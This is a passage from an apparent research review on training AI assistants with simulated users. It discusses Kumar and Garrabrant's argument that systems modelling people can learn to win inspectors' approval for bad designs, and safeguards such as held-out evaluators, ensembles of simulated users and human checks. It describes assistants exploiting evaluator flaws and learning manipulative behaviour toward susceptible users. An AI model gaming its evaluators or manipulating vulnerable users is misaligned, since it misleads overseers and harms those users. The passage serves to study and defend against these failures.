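Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, drew a more radical conclusion from similar worries. They proposed that safety researchers put more work into advanced AI systems that don't model people at all. Their example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, which people then inspect before anyone builds it. The main argument has four premises:

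1. What people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection, because they judge with limited time and information.
2. A system built with a model of people's judgement searches partly for designs that are good and partly for designs that people will approve.
3. Where the two differ, a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.
4. The inspectors rely on the same human judgement that the system has modelled.

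The inspectors' approval is therefore weaker evidence of a good design than it would be if the system knew nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independence in the audit, and compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. Her mark becomes a worse measure of what she knows as she gets better at past papers.

Suppose 20% of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. An approved design then has a 53% chance of being good. If the system learns what inspectors look for and gets 80% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 22%, barely better than the 20% chance for a design picked at random.

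Avoiding models of people only partly solves the problem. If inspectors reject a design, the developers will adjust the system and try again, which also favours designs that pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker, because it acts only when people inspect a design, while a system that models people can search for approval all the time.

They add that mistakes in a system's code would be more dangerous if the system understood people. A system with a good model of human psychology has most of what it needs to manipulate us, and a misplaced minus sign that made it pursue the opposite of our values would be worse than one in a goal about puzzles. A detailed enough model of a person might also have experiences that matter morally.

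Rohin Shah accepted much of this reasoning but disagreed with the proposal. He objected mainly that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want, and a system with that information understands people well. Developers who left that information out would build less useful systems, and others would build the more useful ones anyway. So the proposal would matter mainly if nearly everyone agreed to hold back, or if one developer was far enough ahead to do so alone.

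The transit example can also illustrate this objection. Suppose modelling people makes the system much better at its job, so that 80% of its designs are good, while inspectors still approve 80% of the bad ones. An approved design now has an 82% chance of being good, compared with 53% without a model of people. But approval raises that chance only slightly from the 80% of designs that were good before inspection. The developer needs some other way to check the share of good designs, since inspection no longer provides one.

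Shah also objects that keeping a system from learning about people would mean giving up much of the feedback used to oversee it. People can make a system safer by reviewing both its answers and how it reaches them, but a system trained on these reviews learns about the reviewers. In a conversation with Shah published in 2021, Garrabrant replied that checking that a system isn't thinking about people at all may be easier than telling harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones. The two agreed that the risks differ in kind, and disagreed mainly about how well oversight is likely to work.

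Whether an AI system can do without a model of people may depend on its task. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a scientific system that works without one. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a transit network is hard to specify without describing its passengers. A conversational assistant can hardly avoid modelling people, because it learns from human writing and its job is to respond to people.

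The argument about audits also applies to an assistant trained on simulated users, and here it is much easier to act on. Once the assistant has been trained on a simulated user, a high score with that user is weak evidence of how it will do with other people. The developer can't stop the assistant from modelling people, but can keep some measure of people's reactions out of its training and use it for testing.

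### Separate models for training and testing

The easiest way to do this is to train on one simulated user and test on another. *LOGIGEN* supports this approach, since a decline showed up when GPT-4.1 simulated the user but not when DeepSeek did. The study by Suh and colleagues also supports it, since tests with a held-out fine-tuned user ranked the assistants in the same order as tests with people, wherever both were used.

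But testing with a held-out simulated user still overstated the benefit of training. In these tests, the assistant trained on the plain role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people hardly distinguished between them. This is probably because the same judges scored the test conversations and supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they score highly. On WildBench, where Suh and colleagues used different judges, the same assistant beat the untrained one in only 55% of comparisons. Evaluators therefore need judges, as well as simulated users, that were not used in training.

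A held-out simulated user also can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the simulated user in training, and different language models tend to misjudge people in similar ways. The held-out user becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of the assistant, for example by training 100 versions and releasing the one that does best with it.

### Several models that disagree

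Another safeguard is to train on several simulated users and count a reply as good only if all of them rate it highly. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a second simulated user that also has one weakness, for a different phrase that appears in one reply in 100. If the developer uses the lower of the two ratings, only a reply with both phrases can exploit them. When the phrases occur independently, that is one reply in 10,000, and the chance of finding one among 500 replies is about 5%, compared with 99% for a single user's weakness. Among 10,000 replies, the chance rises to 63%. Adding users therefore delays exploitation only if their weaknesses differ.

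None of these training studies tested this method. They did test variety in the simulated users, with mixed results. The more varied customer in *LOGIGEN* produced a more robust agent, and personas improved Suh and colleagues' role-player. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents that practised on it scored an average of 29.5 with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised on GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine. The training tests didn't include people, which is a serious gap because, in the same study, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 64% of real customers but with 82% to 84% of those played by leading language models.

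Training with more difficult simulated users doesn't always help either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced sentences in a simulated customer's messages with a marker for inaudible speech. On one set of retail tasks, when each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost, an agent trained on complete messages succeeded 41.2% of the time. An agent trained with that same 40% chance of loss succeeded 39.2% of the time, and it also did worse than the first agent when messages were complete. Across two sets of tasks and two sizes of agent, standard training on incomplete messages never produced a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs.

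Standard training gives every step in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets no more than a pointless repetition. Bao and colleagues instead assign credit by comparing steps taken in similar situations, which raised one agent's success on booking tasks with incomplete messages from 72.0% to 76.8%. A realistic simulated user may therefore be of little use if the training method doesn't let the assistant learn from it. The gaps in the messages were random, though, which makes them a crude model of a customer who hasn't thought to mention something.

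### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also limit how strongly training optimises for the simulated rating. In the example with the closing question, the real rating peaks at about 8.8 when the developer chooses from 14 replies. The simulated rating keeps rising after that, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. In *LOGIGEN*, too, the peak was visible only in the test with a different customer. Early stopping therefore requires an independent test. It also works only if the assistant learns useful behaviour before it learns to exploit the simulated user's flaw, and Williams and colleagues' assistants learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

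Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two. A fine-tuned simulated user learns how people respond to the assistants in its training data, so its replies may become less realistic as training changes the new assistant and the conversations become less like that data. Shorter simulations would keep these errors from building up. But an assistant trained this way might never learn to ask a clarifying question whose benefit appears three turns later. Suh and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, or their suggestion of a simulated user that signals when it is unsure.

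### Checks on people

The study by Suh and colleagues is itself the best evidence for periodically testing the assistant with people, since only its human participants revealed how little training with the plain role-player had achieved. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, a test that a developer could afford to run a few times during training. The same conversations could be used to retrain the simulated user on how people respond to the assistant's current behavior, which Suh and colleagues also suggest but haven't tried.

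A check of that size can detect a change in what people prefer on average, but it could easily miss harm to a small group. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 90 people has a 16% chance of including none, and will usually include only one or two. Asking those users which reply they prefer wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' study liked the harmful replies.

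A simulated user may be the better tool for this problem. Williams and colleagues compared their trained assistant's replies to nearly identical requests from two users, one described as dependent and the other as independent. The simulated users don't have to react like people, because the evidence is the assistant's replies. The evaluator does have to guess which differences between users the assistant has learned to exploit, and a general safety benchmark won't help with that. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.
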